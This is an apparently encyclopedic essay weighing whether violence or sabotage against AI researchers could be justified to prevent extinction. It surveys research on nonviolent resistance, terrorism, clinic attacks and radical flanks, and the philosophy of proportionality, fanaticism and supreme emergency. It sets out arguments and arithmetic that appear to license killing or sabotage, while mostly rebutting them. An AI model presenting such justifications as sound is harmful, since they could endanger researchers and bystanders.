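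These predictions are plausible, but the post offers little evidence for them. One commenter objected that violent environmental groups do not seem to have had much effect on mainstream climate campaigners, because the two are clearly distinct. Another pointed out that people who favour violence are unlikely to correct the post in public, so its mistakes may go unchallenged. The author admitted leaving out the best case for violence, partly for fear of being quoted out of context. Some of the effects could also be the opposite of those predicted. A government that took control of AI for security reasons might slow commercial development, or it might speed up military development.

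The post's prediction that a single act of violence would probably brand the whole movement as extremist for good looks too strong, at least for the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, which campaign groups condemned. Within six months of the attack, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' letter on pacing AI, and two members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The attack may still have done harm, since nobody knows how much support these efforts would have had without it. There is also no sign that it slowed AI development.

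The post argues that a backlash would matter even to someone who thinks extinction is almost certain, because a rise from 98% to 99% would still be a catastrophic loss. With 8 billion people at risk, it would mean 80 million more expected deaths. For someone who starts at 98%, b cannot be more than 2 percentage points, while r could in principle be much larger. But people usually reach such a high estimate because they believe that many rivals are racing to build the technology and that almost nothing will stop them. If so, one attack is very unlikely to stop them either, and r must be tiny.

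### Delay and attention

A defender of violence could reply that even a short delay is valuable. One of Yudkowsky's readers, defending local campaigns rather than violence, suggests that if Google's AI laboratory closed, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or learn how to control AI. The same argument applies to a delay caused by violence, and it is a good answer to the claim that r is exactly zero.

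However, delaying one company does little to delay the rest of the world if its rivals are close behind. People also have to be able to use the extra time. Governments have to be willing to talk to each other to agree a treaty, and lawmakers are more likely to act if they can meet campaigners without embarrassment. If the predictions about backlash are even partly right, violence would gain a little time but make that time harder to use. A law that caused the same delay would not have this drawback. Another reader similarly argued that some local efforts help to build a coalition for worldwide action, but that political violence makes that harder. This reply still assumes that the damage to cooperation would outweigh the value of the delay, which nobody has measured.

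Violence might also help by drawing attention to the danger, or by frightening people into changing what they do, as another commenter suggested. Attacks do attract attention, but *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that journalists will concentrate on threats, victims and the police rather than the dangers of AI. Bad publicity might help an obscure cause, but AI risk was no longer obscure by the time of the attack on Altman's home. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement about extinction three years earlier. The effects of fear are also hard to control, since it might persuade one executive to leave and another to work faster and more secretly.

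Yudkowsky argues indirectly that violence would harm the cause. Some people who want faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent, and he infers that they expect to benefit if someone responds with violence. That is weak evidence, because they may only want to make their opponents look inconsistent. The record of earlier movements is a better guide, and Yudkowsky says that nonviolent movements have statistically done better.

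## What studies show about violence and political success

Yudkowsky's remark about nonviolent movements fits a well-known finding in political science, but that finding is based mostly on revolutions and civil wars. Studies of terrorism, public opinion and attacks on abortion clinics are closer to the case of someone who hopes to change technology policy with one attack, but none is a close match, and their results are more mixed.

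### Revolutions and civil wars

Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all sought to overthrow a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence for a territory. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

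Stephan and Chenoweth offer two explanations for why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, because joining one is less dangerous and fewer people have moral objections to it. Governments also find it harder to justify attacking unarmed people, so they are more likely to lose support when they do. Stephan and Chenoweth also expected soldiers and police to change sides more readily when protesters were unarmed, but found no significant effect.

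Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 2019 and found almost the same gap, with 51% of nonviolent campaigns succeeding and 26% of violent ones. But both methods have become less successful. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth attributes much of the decline to the movements themselves. At their peak, nonviolent campaigns involved an average of 2.7% of the population in the 1990s, but only 1.3% after 2010. More than half of the recent ones also had a violent fringe, up from about a third.

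These figures may overstate how often nonviolence succeeds, because failed protests are often missing from the record. If the police crush a movement in its first week, it may never appear in a history book, whereas a failed civil war will. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge this problem. But they also took much of their data on violent campaigns from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so small armed groups that failed early are missing too, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

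Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, tested how much the missing protests could matter. He re-ran eight statistical models from a later book by Chenoweth and Stephan, which try to separate the effect of nonviolence from other influences, such as a country's population. In three of the eight, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it. He then added one imaginary failed nonviolent campaign to the 134 campaigns in the fullest model that did show a significant advantage. This usually made the result insignificant.

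This is a serious weakness, but the model was also a hard test for nonviolence. It adjusted for the number of participants, although attracting more participants is one of the main ways nonviolence is supposed to work. When Dworschak dropped that adjustment, nonviolence's advantage grew and failures missing from the data mattered less, though factors the model left out could still explain the advantage. He concludes that the evidence is inconclusive, not that violence works better.

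Alexei Anisin objects to how the researchers classified campaigns. They labelled each one by its main method, so a mass movement could count as nonviolent even if some members threw stones. In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), he created separate categories for campaigns with rioting and campaigns that fought back against state violence, and he added cases from the nineteenth century. With these changes, 48% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and campaigns with some unarmed or reactive violence succeeded more often.

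Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that Anisin's labels are questionable too. He classed the 1991–93 uprising in Madagascar as unarmed violence, although only 2% of its 147 recorded events involved stone-throwing. They also suggest that size could explain his result. A large movement is more likely to win, and also more likely to include people who throw stones and to have reporters there who see them do it. They quote the sociologist William Gamson, who thought that "violence is more a symptom of success than a cause".

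Popularity could also distort the original comparison. Onken and colleagues cite research suggesting that movements with wide support tend to choose nonviolence, while those without it are more likely to take up arms. Nonviolent campaigns may therefore win partly because they were already popular. A defender of violence could argue that armed groups fail because they are weak and would have failed with peaceful methods too, which may be true but is not evidence that violence helped them.

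Even if the gap between 53% and 26% is real, those figures do not give the odds of success for a campaign to regulate AI. Stephan and Chenoweth left out movements for social and economic reform, including the American civil rights movement. A revolution can succeed because soldiers refuse to fire or rebels defeat them, but a campaign for a new law has to win over legislators. Still, the research undermines the common assumption that violence is the most powerful method available and that people who reject it give up their best chance of success.

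### Terrorist groups and their demands

Terrorists usually try to change a government's policy rather than defeat its army, so their record is somewhat more relevant. Abrahms (2006) studied the 28 groups on the US State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 stated policy aims. The Jerusalem Post lists the three successes: Hezbollah drove international peacekeepers and later Israeli forces out of Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won partial control of areas of Sri Lanka. All three concerned territory or troops. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers consistently failed.

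Abrahms explains this with a theory from social psychology that people judge an opponent's aims by his actions. If a group kills civilians, the public is likely to conclude that the group wants to destroy their society, which makes concessions look pointless. Someone who attacked an AI researcher to get a safety law passed might similarly convince people that he wanted to kill researchers, and they would pay less attention to the proposed law.

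The 7% figure has its own problems. Many of the groups had extreme aims, such as the destruction of Israel or a communist revolution in Greece, and might have failed by any method. Abrahms did not compare them with nonviolent groups that had the same aims. All 28 groups were also still active, so his sample would miss a group that got what it wanted and disbanded. Abrahms replies that the groups had been active since 1978 on average, which gave them plenty of time to succeed.

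Looser definitions of success produce higher figures. Robert Pape examined 11 campaigns of suicide terrorism and linked six of them to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that Pape counted small concessions as victories, including Israel's release of a Hamas leader from prison, and that ten of the 11 campaigns targeted the same three countries. In later research on 124 campaigns by militant groups, Abrahms found that about 30% won at least partial compliance with at least one demand. But groups that fought soldiers and police succeeded far more often than groups that attacked civilians, a category that includes people who work for AI companies.

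Abrahms accepts that terrorism often brings attention. In 1974, two years after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli Olympians in Munich, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to address its General Assembly. This is good evidence that violence can put an obscure cause on the agenda. But AI risk is no longer obscure, and Abrahms treats attention as a step towards a group's aims, not a success in itself.

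### Attacks on abortion clinics

The closest measured case of violence against people who provide a contested service comes from the United States, where opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 serious attacks on clinics and their staff between 1973 and 2003. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2010) compared 140 counties before and after their first attack, using other counties to account for national trends. Most attacks damaged buildings, so the study mainly concerns sabotage, although some attackers murdered people. Nearly half of the counties had only one attack, so the results are more relevant to a single act of violence than research on long wars is.

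In counties where abortion providers were attacked, the number of providers relative to the population fell by 6–9% and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%, and both stayed lower for several years. But abortions increased in counties within 50 miles. Jacobson and Royer estimate that this increase offset about 65% of the decline at clinics, though their margin of error is wide enough that it may have offset the entire decline.

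Birth records similarly suggest that most women who would have had an abortion locally went elsewhere. Births to women living in the attacked counties rose by about 1% between seven and eleven months after an attack, then returned to normal. That came to roughly 5,700 extra births across all 140 counties, while abortions performed in those counties fell by 46,000 to 70,000 in the year after an attack.

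Jacobson and Royer conclude that the abortion clinic attackers failed to obstruct the market for abortions. The attackers might disagree, since someone who thinks abortion is murder would count 5,700 births as 5,700 lives saved. Stopping a small part of AI research does not save a corresponding share of lives, so someone who wants to prevent extinction cannot make the same argument.

Some evidence suggests that fear changed what providers did. In a 2005 survey, 23% of clinics reported that at least one employee had resigned that year because of violence, harassment or intimidation. Services also declined no more where attacks had done more expensive damage, so physical damage cannot fully explain the decline. Murders and attempted murders had a much larger estimated effect than other attacks, but that estimate is based on only three cases, and Jacobson and Royer warn against inferring too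 much from it.

Jacobson and Royer's method could also miss a nationwide effect. If a murder in one state frightened doctors everywhere, the comparison counties would change too, and the study would understate the effect. By the early 2000s, the national abortion rate had fallen by more than a quarter from its peak, and the number of providers per woman by more than 40%. Jacobson and Royer cannot tell how much of this decline, if any, the violence caused. They do report one effect on national policy, contrary to what the attackers wanted: the violence prompted President Clinton to sign a 1994 law that made it a federal crime to block access to clinics.

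Jacobson and Royer expect similar results wherever people badly want something and can get it from another supplier. They cite a study of suicide bombings on Israeli buses, which found that frequent passengers did not change their habits in the long run. Demand for AI is strong, and most customers can easily switch companies. A leading AI laboratory would be harder to replace than a clinic, so less of its work might move elsewhere, at least for a while, but its rivals are already doing similar work.

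### Public opinion after violence

Campaigners for a law need public support, and the best evidence on how violence affects that support comes from the United States in the 1960s. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. Nonviolent protests, especially ones that police or vigilantes attacked, brought sympathetic coverage of civil rights demands. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in nearby counties. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about controlling disorder.

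Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, and may have decided that year's presidential election. Places with riots differ in many ways from places without them, so he used rainfall to help isolate the effect. Rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, so if rainy places vote differently from otherwise similar dry ones, the protests are a plausible cause.

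These were large riots at a time of intense racial conflict, and some of the backlash probably depended on that. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Blei, who wrote about the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that racial attitudes have changed and that the destruction in the 1960s was far greater than in more recent riots. One attack on an executive's house would probably change far fewer votes. Wasow's finding about news coverage may apply better to such an attack, and it fits the prediction that journalists would concentrate on the crime.

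There is also evidence that violence can win concessions from the public. Jacobson and Royer cite the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor, who found that Palestinian attacks made Israelis in the targeted areas more willing to give up territory and accept a Palestinian state. This finding is a counterexample to the view that violence always hardens opinion. But those Israelis faced a sustained campaign and could hope that concessions would end it. A lone attacker has no one to negotiate on his behalf and cannot promise that other people will stop.

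Experiments allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can give similar people different accounts of the same protest. Psychologists who pooled a number of these experiments found that reading about nonviolent protest increased support for the cause by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12). Violent protest therefore did not bring the benefit that nonviolent protest did, but the experiments did not show that it reduced support below where it started.

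Publication bias could affect this result, since journals prefer clear findings and researchers may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. People may also react differently to a short article than to months of real news. Another set of six experiments, by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, did find that extreme protest made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. But according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they counted a protest as extreme if it was "harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both", so the result is not about violence alone.

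### The radical flank effect

An attack could make people dislike the attacker but think better of his moderate allies. A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, and the radical flank effect is the help or harm it brings to the moderates.

The sociologist Herbert Haines looked for this effect in the funding of civil rights groups. According to *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, a review on an online forum, he found that white donors gave moderate groups more money, and that radical Black organisations did not cause a white backlash against the moderates. This supports the idea that radicals can make moderates look like better partners. But donations could have risen for many other reasons during a decade of marches and new laws, and many of the organisations that Haines classed as radical were militant without being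 violent.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical faction affects support for a movement's moderates, using experiments about climate and animal rights campaigns. People who read about a radical faction identified with and supported the moderate faction more, because it seemed less radical by comparison. The radical tactics included property destruction and violence, so this is some of the best evidence that violence can help a movement's moderates.

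Dasch, Bellm and colleagues got a weaker result in *The Radical Flank*. They showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in an experiment about a British university's catering and to 455 people in another about fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it only reduced support for the radicals.

The best-known recent evidence from a real protest is about nonviolent disruption. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after, and found that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. The change appeared within two weeks and may not have lasted. Traffic jams make people angry but not afraid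 of being killed, so the result is little evidence of how the public would respond to an attempted murder.

Among 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns against governments or occupiers between 1900 and 2006, those with an armed struggle alongside them were no more likely to succeed than those without one. They also tended to attract fewer participants, which lowered their chances. Chenoweth adds that violence at the edges of a movement gives the authorities an excuse to repress all of it. Cause and effect are hard to separate, however, since people may take up arms because a peaceful campaign is already failing.

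Moderates benefit only if the public sees them as different from the radicals. Campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home, which may have helped people make that distinction. Critics such as The Dossier work against it by arguing that the moderates' beliefs lead to violence. Finding out which message had more influence would require surveying the same people before and after the attack, as in the surveys around the M25 protest. Even then, greater sympathy for a campaign group would not necessarily mean more votes for a law.

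The 7% figure is the share of their aims that organised groups achieved, mostly after decades of activity. Someone who expects extinction might think a 7% chance of success well worth taking, but there is no obvious reason to think a single attack would have one. The failures may also have done harm. If Wasow is right about 1968, violence helped to elect a president whom many of the protesters opposed. A similar failure over AI could lose the votes needed to pass a law that might have worked.

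## Proportionality when the stakes are enormous

A defender of violence could accept that an attack would probably fail and still think it worth trying because so much is at stake. If an act has some chance of saving everyone who will ever live, almost any harm it causes could seem proportionate.

### Harm to the liable and harm to everyone else

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm. The limit on what they are liable to depends on how much harm they would otherwise cause and how responsible they are for it. Angela, who was about to slap Victoria over the tomato juice, may be liable to a push, but not to the flamethrower.

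Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable to it, such as a researcher's neighbours. Only a lesser-evil justification could permit such harm. McMahan thinks it would be wrong to destroy a military target if doing so would save 20 civilians but kill 10 others as a side effect.

He sets an even higher standard for killing innocent people as a means to an end. He supposes that killing five people as a side effect of saving 100 would be just about proportionate. Killing five as a means of saving 100 would then clearly be wrong. It might still be wrong if it saved 300, but it would be permissible if it saved 10,000.

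Liability and lesser-evil justifications can be combined. Suppose a man is partly responsible for a threat and liable only to a broken arm, but nothing short of killing him would stop the threat. McMahan thinks killing him could still be permissible if the threat were grave enough. His liability would justify part of the harm, and the rest would be justified as the lesser evil. A defender of violence could therefore claim that AI researchers are liable to some lesser harm and that the size of the danger justifies going further, without having to show that they are liable to be killed.

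Philosophers also disagree about whether people who each contribute slightly to a serious harm are liable to be killed. McMahan imagines 1,000 people, each about to press a button that adds a barely perceptible amount to an innocent person's pain. Together they will torture the person for hours, and a rescuer can prevent this only by killing all 1,000. Several eminent philosophers told him that the rescuer may do so. McMahan tentatively disagrees, because killing any one of them would barely reduce the victim's pain. This reason for sparing them hardly applies to AI researchers if the danger is real, since even a small addition to the risk of extinction is much worse than a barely perceptible pain.

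### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimated in 2013 how much an existential catastrophe would cost. He supposed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and could support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so the expected value of lowering the risk by that much is:

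10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives

This was his most conservative estimate, because it leaves out people settling other planets and minds running on computers. When he included computer minds, he put the number of possible lives at 10⁵² or more, and the same tiny reduction in risk would be worth 10⁴⁴ lives.

Bostrom was writing about which good causes deserve priority, but a defender of violence could combine his figure with McMahan's example. If saving 10,000 people justifies killing five, and the same ratio holds for larger numbers, then an act worth 100 million lives could justify killing 50,000 innocent people. The attacker would only have to believe that their deaths lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, and he could easily persuade himself of that.

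### What the act prevents and what it provokes

One reply is that an attacker may count only the lives that his own act can be expected to save. The philosopher Thomas Hurka makes a similar point about the 2001 war in Afghanistan in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. Many people compared the number of Afghan civilians killed with the 3,000 people who died in the September 11 attacks. Hurka thinks they should have compared it with the number of people the war would save from later attacks, because no war could save people who were already dead. Similarly, an attacker can't count 10¹⁶ lives just because a catastrophe would mean losing that many, and he may not be able to count any if his victim would be replaced.

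This reply is correct but does not go far enough. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives is already an estimate of what a particular act would achieve, and it is huge even though the act barely lowers the risk. If an attack lowers the risk at all, the expected number of lives saved will be large.

The attacker also has to count any increase in existential risk that his attack causes. By the earlier formula for net benefit, if the backlash raises the risk by more than the attack lowers it, a larger estimate of the stakes increases the net loss. This reply holds regardless of how much future people count morally or how one should weigh tiny probabilities.

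An attacker might object that the backlash is other people's fault, since a frightened company that rushes its work, or a government that stops listening to campaigners, has made its own choice. McMahan imagines that a country is fighting a just war and its enemy threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon unless the country stops fighting. He finds it hard to believe that the country may ignore those deaths because the enemy would cause them, although he thinks they should count for somewhat less than deaths the country caused directly. Hurka gives the real example of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. NATO had a just cause for defending Czechoslovakia, but hardly anyone believes it should have done so, since the fighting might have led to a global nuclear war.

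Hurka can't decide how much to discount harms of this kind, but he thinks people defending themselves have more right to disregard them than outsiders who intervene for others. An attacker who claims to act for humanity is partly defending himself but mostly intervening for others. In any case, a discount would not help him much. It might reduce his share of the blame, but he aims to make extinction less likely, and an attack that makes it more likely fails at that no matter who is to blame.

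This reply is vulnerable because it depends on an estimate nobody can make precisely. If an attack would lower the risk overall, the enormous stakes would count in its favour. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a way to stop enormous stakes from dominating the calculation.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

One option is to deny that a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a large and certain one. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is difficult. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that is good for 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each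 one seems worth accepting. But after 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of risky options must have one of three unattractive features. Reckless theories recommend giving up a certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Timid theories at some point let a slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the reward. A theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. Timid theories can also make the best choice depend on events far away in space and time that the choice can't affect.

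Hayden Wilkinson accepts something very close to recklessness in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020). He describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours saving the one person, but he argues that funding the research is better.

One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley. Suppose that the donor rejects fanaticism and is uncertain, in the right way, about how much good or bad happened there. Wilkinson shows that the donor must then judge the world to be a better prospect if he takes the gamble. Yet the donor also knows that if he spent years studying the Indus Valley, he would decide that the gamble was no better, whatever he found out. This seems irrational, especially as neither donation can change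 the past. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this type against objections by Russell and Goodsell.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post about the devil's tickets, treats formal decision theory as a tool that breaks when values are huge. It argues that people can put the theory aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. A defender of violence who agreed would also have to put aside the calculation that made 50,000 deaths look acceptable, although this response may look like an evasion of Wilkinson's argument.

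Even if Wilkinson is right, it does not follow that anyone may kill for a tiny chance of saving the future. He is comparing how good two options are, and Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that people ought always to choose the best prospect. Wilkinson's donor also lets someone die of malaria but does not kill anyone. And a consistent fanatic would have to consider the tiny chance that his attack causes the extinction he fears. He has no obvious reason to think this chance is smaller than the chance that the attack prevents extinction.

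Ignoring tiny probabilities would not be a complete answer either. It would rule out a justification based on lowering the risk by one millionth of a percentage point, but not one from an attacker who believed his attack would lower it by 1 in 10,000. People routinely wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks.

### People who may never exist

Another option is to leave future people out of the calculation. Defensive force normally protects people from harm, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they aren't harmed. McMahan thinks preventing harm is more likely to justify harming bystanders than providing an extra benefit is, such as making the rich even richer. Bringing happy people into existence doesn't quite fit either category, and it isn't clearly a rescue.

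Some philosophers go further and think that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of people who are alive when it happens. This implies that if everyone freely decided not to have children, the end of humanity would not be bad at all, which many people find hard to accept.

A more moderate view is that the loss of future lives is very bad, and a good reason for governments to spend money on safety, but can't help to justify killing. Hurka places a similar restriction on which benefits count. He points out that World War II ended the Depression, but thinks that economic benefits can't make a war proportionate. A supporter of the moderate view would still have to explain why losing the whole future resembles missing out on economic growth. The explanation can't be that the benefits are distant in time, since Hurka counts a nation's self-government a century from now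 in a war's favour.

The problem remains even if we count only people alive now, because there are 8 billion of them. Excluding future people does greatly change Bostrom's example, where reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth 80 present lives instead of 100 million possible ones. At the ratio in McMahan's example, saving 80 lives would not justify killing even one innocent person as a means. But reducing the risk by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 present lives on average, which at the same ratio would justify killing 400 people.

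### Rights and their limits

Many philosophers believe that people's rights limit what others may do to them, even for a very good end. Hurka describes a father whose five daughters each need a different organ transplant. He may not kill a stranger and divide up her organs, even though this would save all five daughters. For the same reason, someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may not treat a researcher's family, or a researcher who is not liable, as a resource for saving others.

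If rights had no exceptions, this would block the conclusion for everyone who is not liable. But then it would be wrong to kill one innocent person even to save a billion, and McMahan observes that very few moral philosophers are such absolutists. Most think a right can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. In the argument from catastrophe, more lives are at stake than any such threshold is likely to require, so this view seems to permit killing in the case at issue. Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency raises the same difficulty for the rules of war.

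However, the threshold applies to what the killing would achieve. In McMahan's example, killing five people saves 10,000. Someone who kills a researcher causes a certain death, but he can't measure its effect on existential risk and may even increase it. Unless he knows that his attack would lower the risk, he can't claim to have passed the threshold, however many lives are at stake.

### The charge that such reasoning excuses atrocities

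Some critics think the reasoning itself is dangerous, and their target is longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who might one day live in our part of the universe. That is 10 billion people, so a longtermist who trusts the arithmetic would leave the billion in poverty. The article argues that treating morality as a numbers game gives people a "moral excuse" to play down future atrocities. Torres once wrote a book defending the general idea of longtermism, but in *Against longtermism* calls it perhaps the most dangerous secular belief system in the world.

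The utilitarian Peter Singer (2021) warns in *The Hinge of History* that a focus on extinction can shrink present problems to almost nothing while justifying almost anything that improves humanity's chances of survival. In the version published by Common Dreams (2021), he credits this point to Torres and compares longtermism with Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes. Singer does not suggest that present longtermists would tolerate atrocities, but he notes that Marx never imagined a regime terrorising people in his name either.

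Bostrom had qualified his view eight years earlier. He recommended maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, but called this a "rule of thumb" and not an absolute principle, because there are clearly other moral ends. He did not explain when those ends should take priority. Toby Ord was more specific in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He warned that people feel entitled to do whatever it takes when something immensely important is at stake and others are slow to act, and said they must never give in to this temptation. He wrote that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause.

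In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill wrote that calculations which seem to justify harming people for the greater good are almost never correct in practice. He also thought it plausible that doing harm is wrong even when it would lead to the best outcome. Another defence, *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, argues that Torres misrepresents the view and discusses what it cannot be used to justify.

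These passages show that leading longtermists reject atrocities, which Singer never denied. He worries about followers who accept the large numbers and ignore the warnings. Ord's warning about damage to the cause would not restrain someone sure that his own case was an exception. MacAskill's second reason is better suited to such a person, because it would apply even if the calculation were right.

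Singer's examples also show that a would-be attacker can be wrong about whether violence will achieve its goal. Stalin's crimes did not produce the society Marx had hoped for, so even someone who shared that goal had no good reason to accept the means. In *The Hinge of History* (The Kathmandu Post, 2021), Singer advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future, such as reducing poverty and improving education. These measures would do some good even if the danger turned out to be smaller than people feared.

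### Sabotage

Sabotage is the hardest case for people who oppose the use of force, because damaging property passes the proportionality test much more easily than killing does. Hardly anyone would value a machine more than a reasonable chance of saving someone's life.

The best-known recent defence of sabotage is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, a 2021 book by the Swedish scholar Andreas Malm. Despite its title, it is not a manual. Malm complains that climate campaigners have protested peacefully for decades while emissions have kept rising. He also thinks they have misremembered history, since movements they admire for their nonviolence, such as the campaign for women's votes in Britain, included people who destroyed property. He wants campaigners to damage equipment that depends on fossil fuels, partly to discourage companies from investing in more of it. Malm accepts that this is violence,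 but considers it far less serious than violence against people, which he rejects.

Philosophers were discussing ecological sabotage long before Malm. Michael Martin argued in 1990 that it does not fit the standard definition of civil disobedience, but that the kinds of argument used to assess civil disobedience can help to assess sabotage too. He saw no reason in principle why good consequences could not justify some sabotage, but he thought saboteurs such as Dave Foreman, a founder of Earth First!, had not fully justified it in actual cases. In 2005, Steve Vanderheiden objected to the US government calling such saboteurs terrorists, because they attacked objects rather than people. He looked to just war ethics and the theory of civil disobedience for the limits saboteurs should observe.

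More recently, Ten-Herng Lai and Chong-Ming Lim have argued that sabotage can be fairer than civil disobedience because it can burden the people responsible for environmental harm, whereas a blocked road mostly inconveniences passing drivers. Sabotage can also be seen as defending others. If a bystander may break a murderer's gun, perhaps he may also break a machine that will contribute to people's deaths. On this view, sabotage is easier to justify than killing, because a person can be liable to lose some property without being liable to lose his life.

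Even so, a small harm is not automatically permissible. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, notes that a proportionate war can still be wrong because less destructive means would achieve the same benefits. Malm can at least point to decades of climate protest, but the proposed ban on superintelligence was only a few months old in late 2026, and talks between the United States and China had barely begun.

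To be justified, sabotage also has to work. As Yudkowsky observed, closing one coal-fired power station prevents some emissions, but stopping a small part of AI research does not save a corresponding share of humanity. So someone could accept Malm's argument about fossil fuels but reject the same argument about AI.

Hurka considers the use of force against a danger that may never arrive, discussing Israel's destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. On the view he outlines, the raid was wrong because the possibility that a country will later misuse its weapons is not enough to justify force against it. A defender of sabotage might answer that AI research is already imposing a risk on everyone, whereas Iraq still had to choose to attack someone. That difference is real, but it would justify sabotage only if destroying the equipment reduced the risk.

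Sabotage can also injure people. A saboteur may intend to damage only an empty building, but he can't be sure it is empty, and firefighters or guards may come. Some campaigns against logging injured people even though the activists' quarrel was with an industry. Wide proportionality requires a saboteur to count these risks, as well as harm to anyone who depends on what he destroys.

Sabotage may lead to violence even if the first saboteur is careful. The law commonly allows people to use some force to protect their property, so a confrontation over a broken machine can leave someone injured. If the damage changes nothing, a saboteur who justified it by the size of the catastrophe has the same reason to try something worse. Malm's rule against harming people is supposed to prevent this, but it restrains only those who accept it.

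Writers who agree about all of these risks can still disagree about sabotage. Malm thinks careful campaigners can keep it separate from attacks on people, and that it makes moderate groups look more reasonable. *You can't trust violence*, written by a campaigner, doubts that the public would respect the distinction and would rather the movement rejected both. The evidence on radical flanks doesn't settle this. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics could help moderates, but their experiments did not test how a government would respond to real damage.

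## Whether extreme danger suspends the rules

Many people who believe in strict moral rules make an exception for disasters. They would not kill an innocent person to save two others, but they hesitate when the alternative is the death of a whole nation. Extinction would be worse, so a defender of violence could argue that the threat of it suspends the ordinary limits on force. Opponents can't dismiss this argument as merely counting lives, because philosophers who take rights seriously have defended such exceptions.

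### Walzer's supreme emergency

The best-known exception is the "supreme emergency" in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill. It is a danger so grave and so close that a government may override the rule against deliberately killing civilians. Walzer points out that imminent defeat is not enough by itself, because the country may lose only some territory or money. A terrible danger that is still far off does not qualify either.

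His example is Britain between the fall of France in the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and he thinks a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably awful. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, but they could operate effectively only at night and were very inaccurate. A 1941 study found that even among the planes that attacked their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Crews could hit a city but not reliably a factory, and in late 1940 the government told them to aim at city centres.

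Walzer thinks this decision was defensible at the time. He describes it as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". Leaders who make this wager must have studied the situation closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives. Their fear must not be hysterical or self-serving. If another way of avoiding the evil has a reasonable chance of working, they must try it instead. Walzer considers even a justified wager a crime, because the civilians have done nothing to lose their rights.

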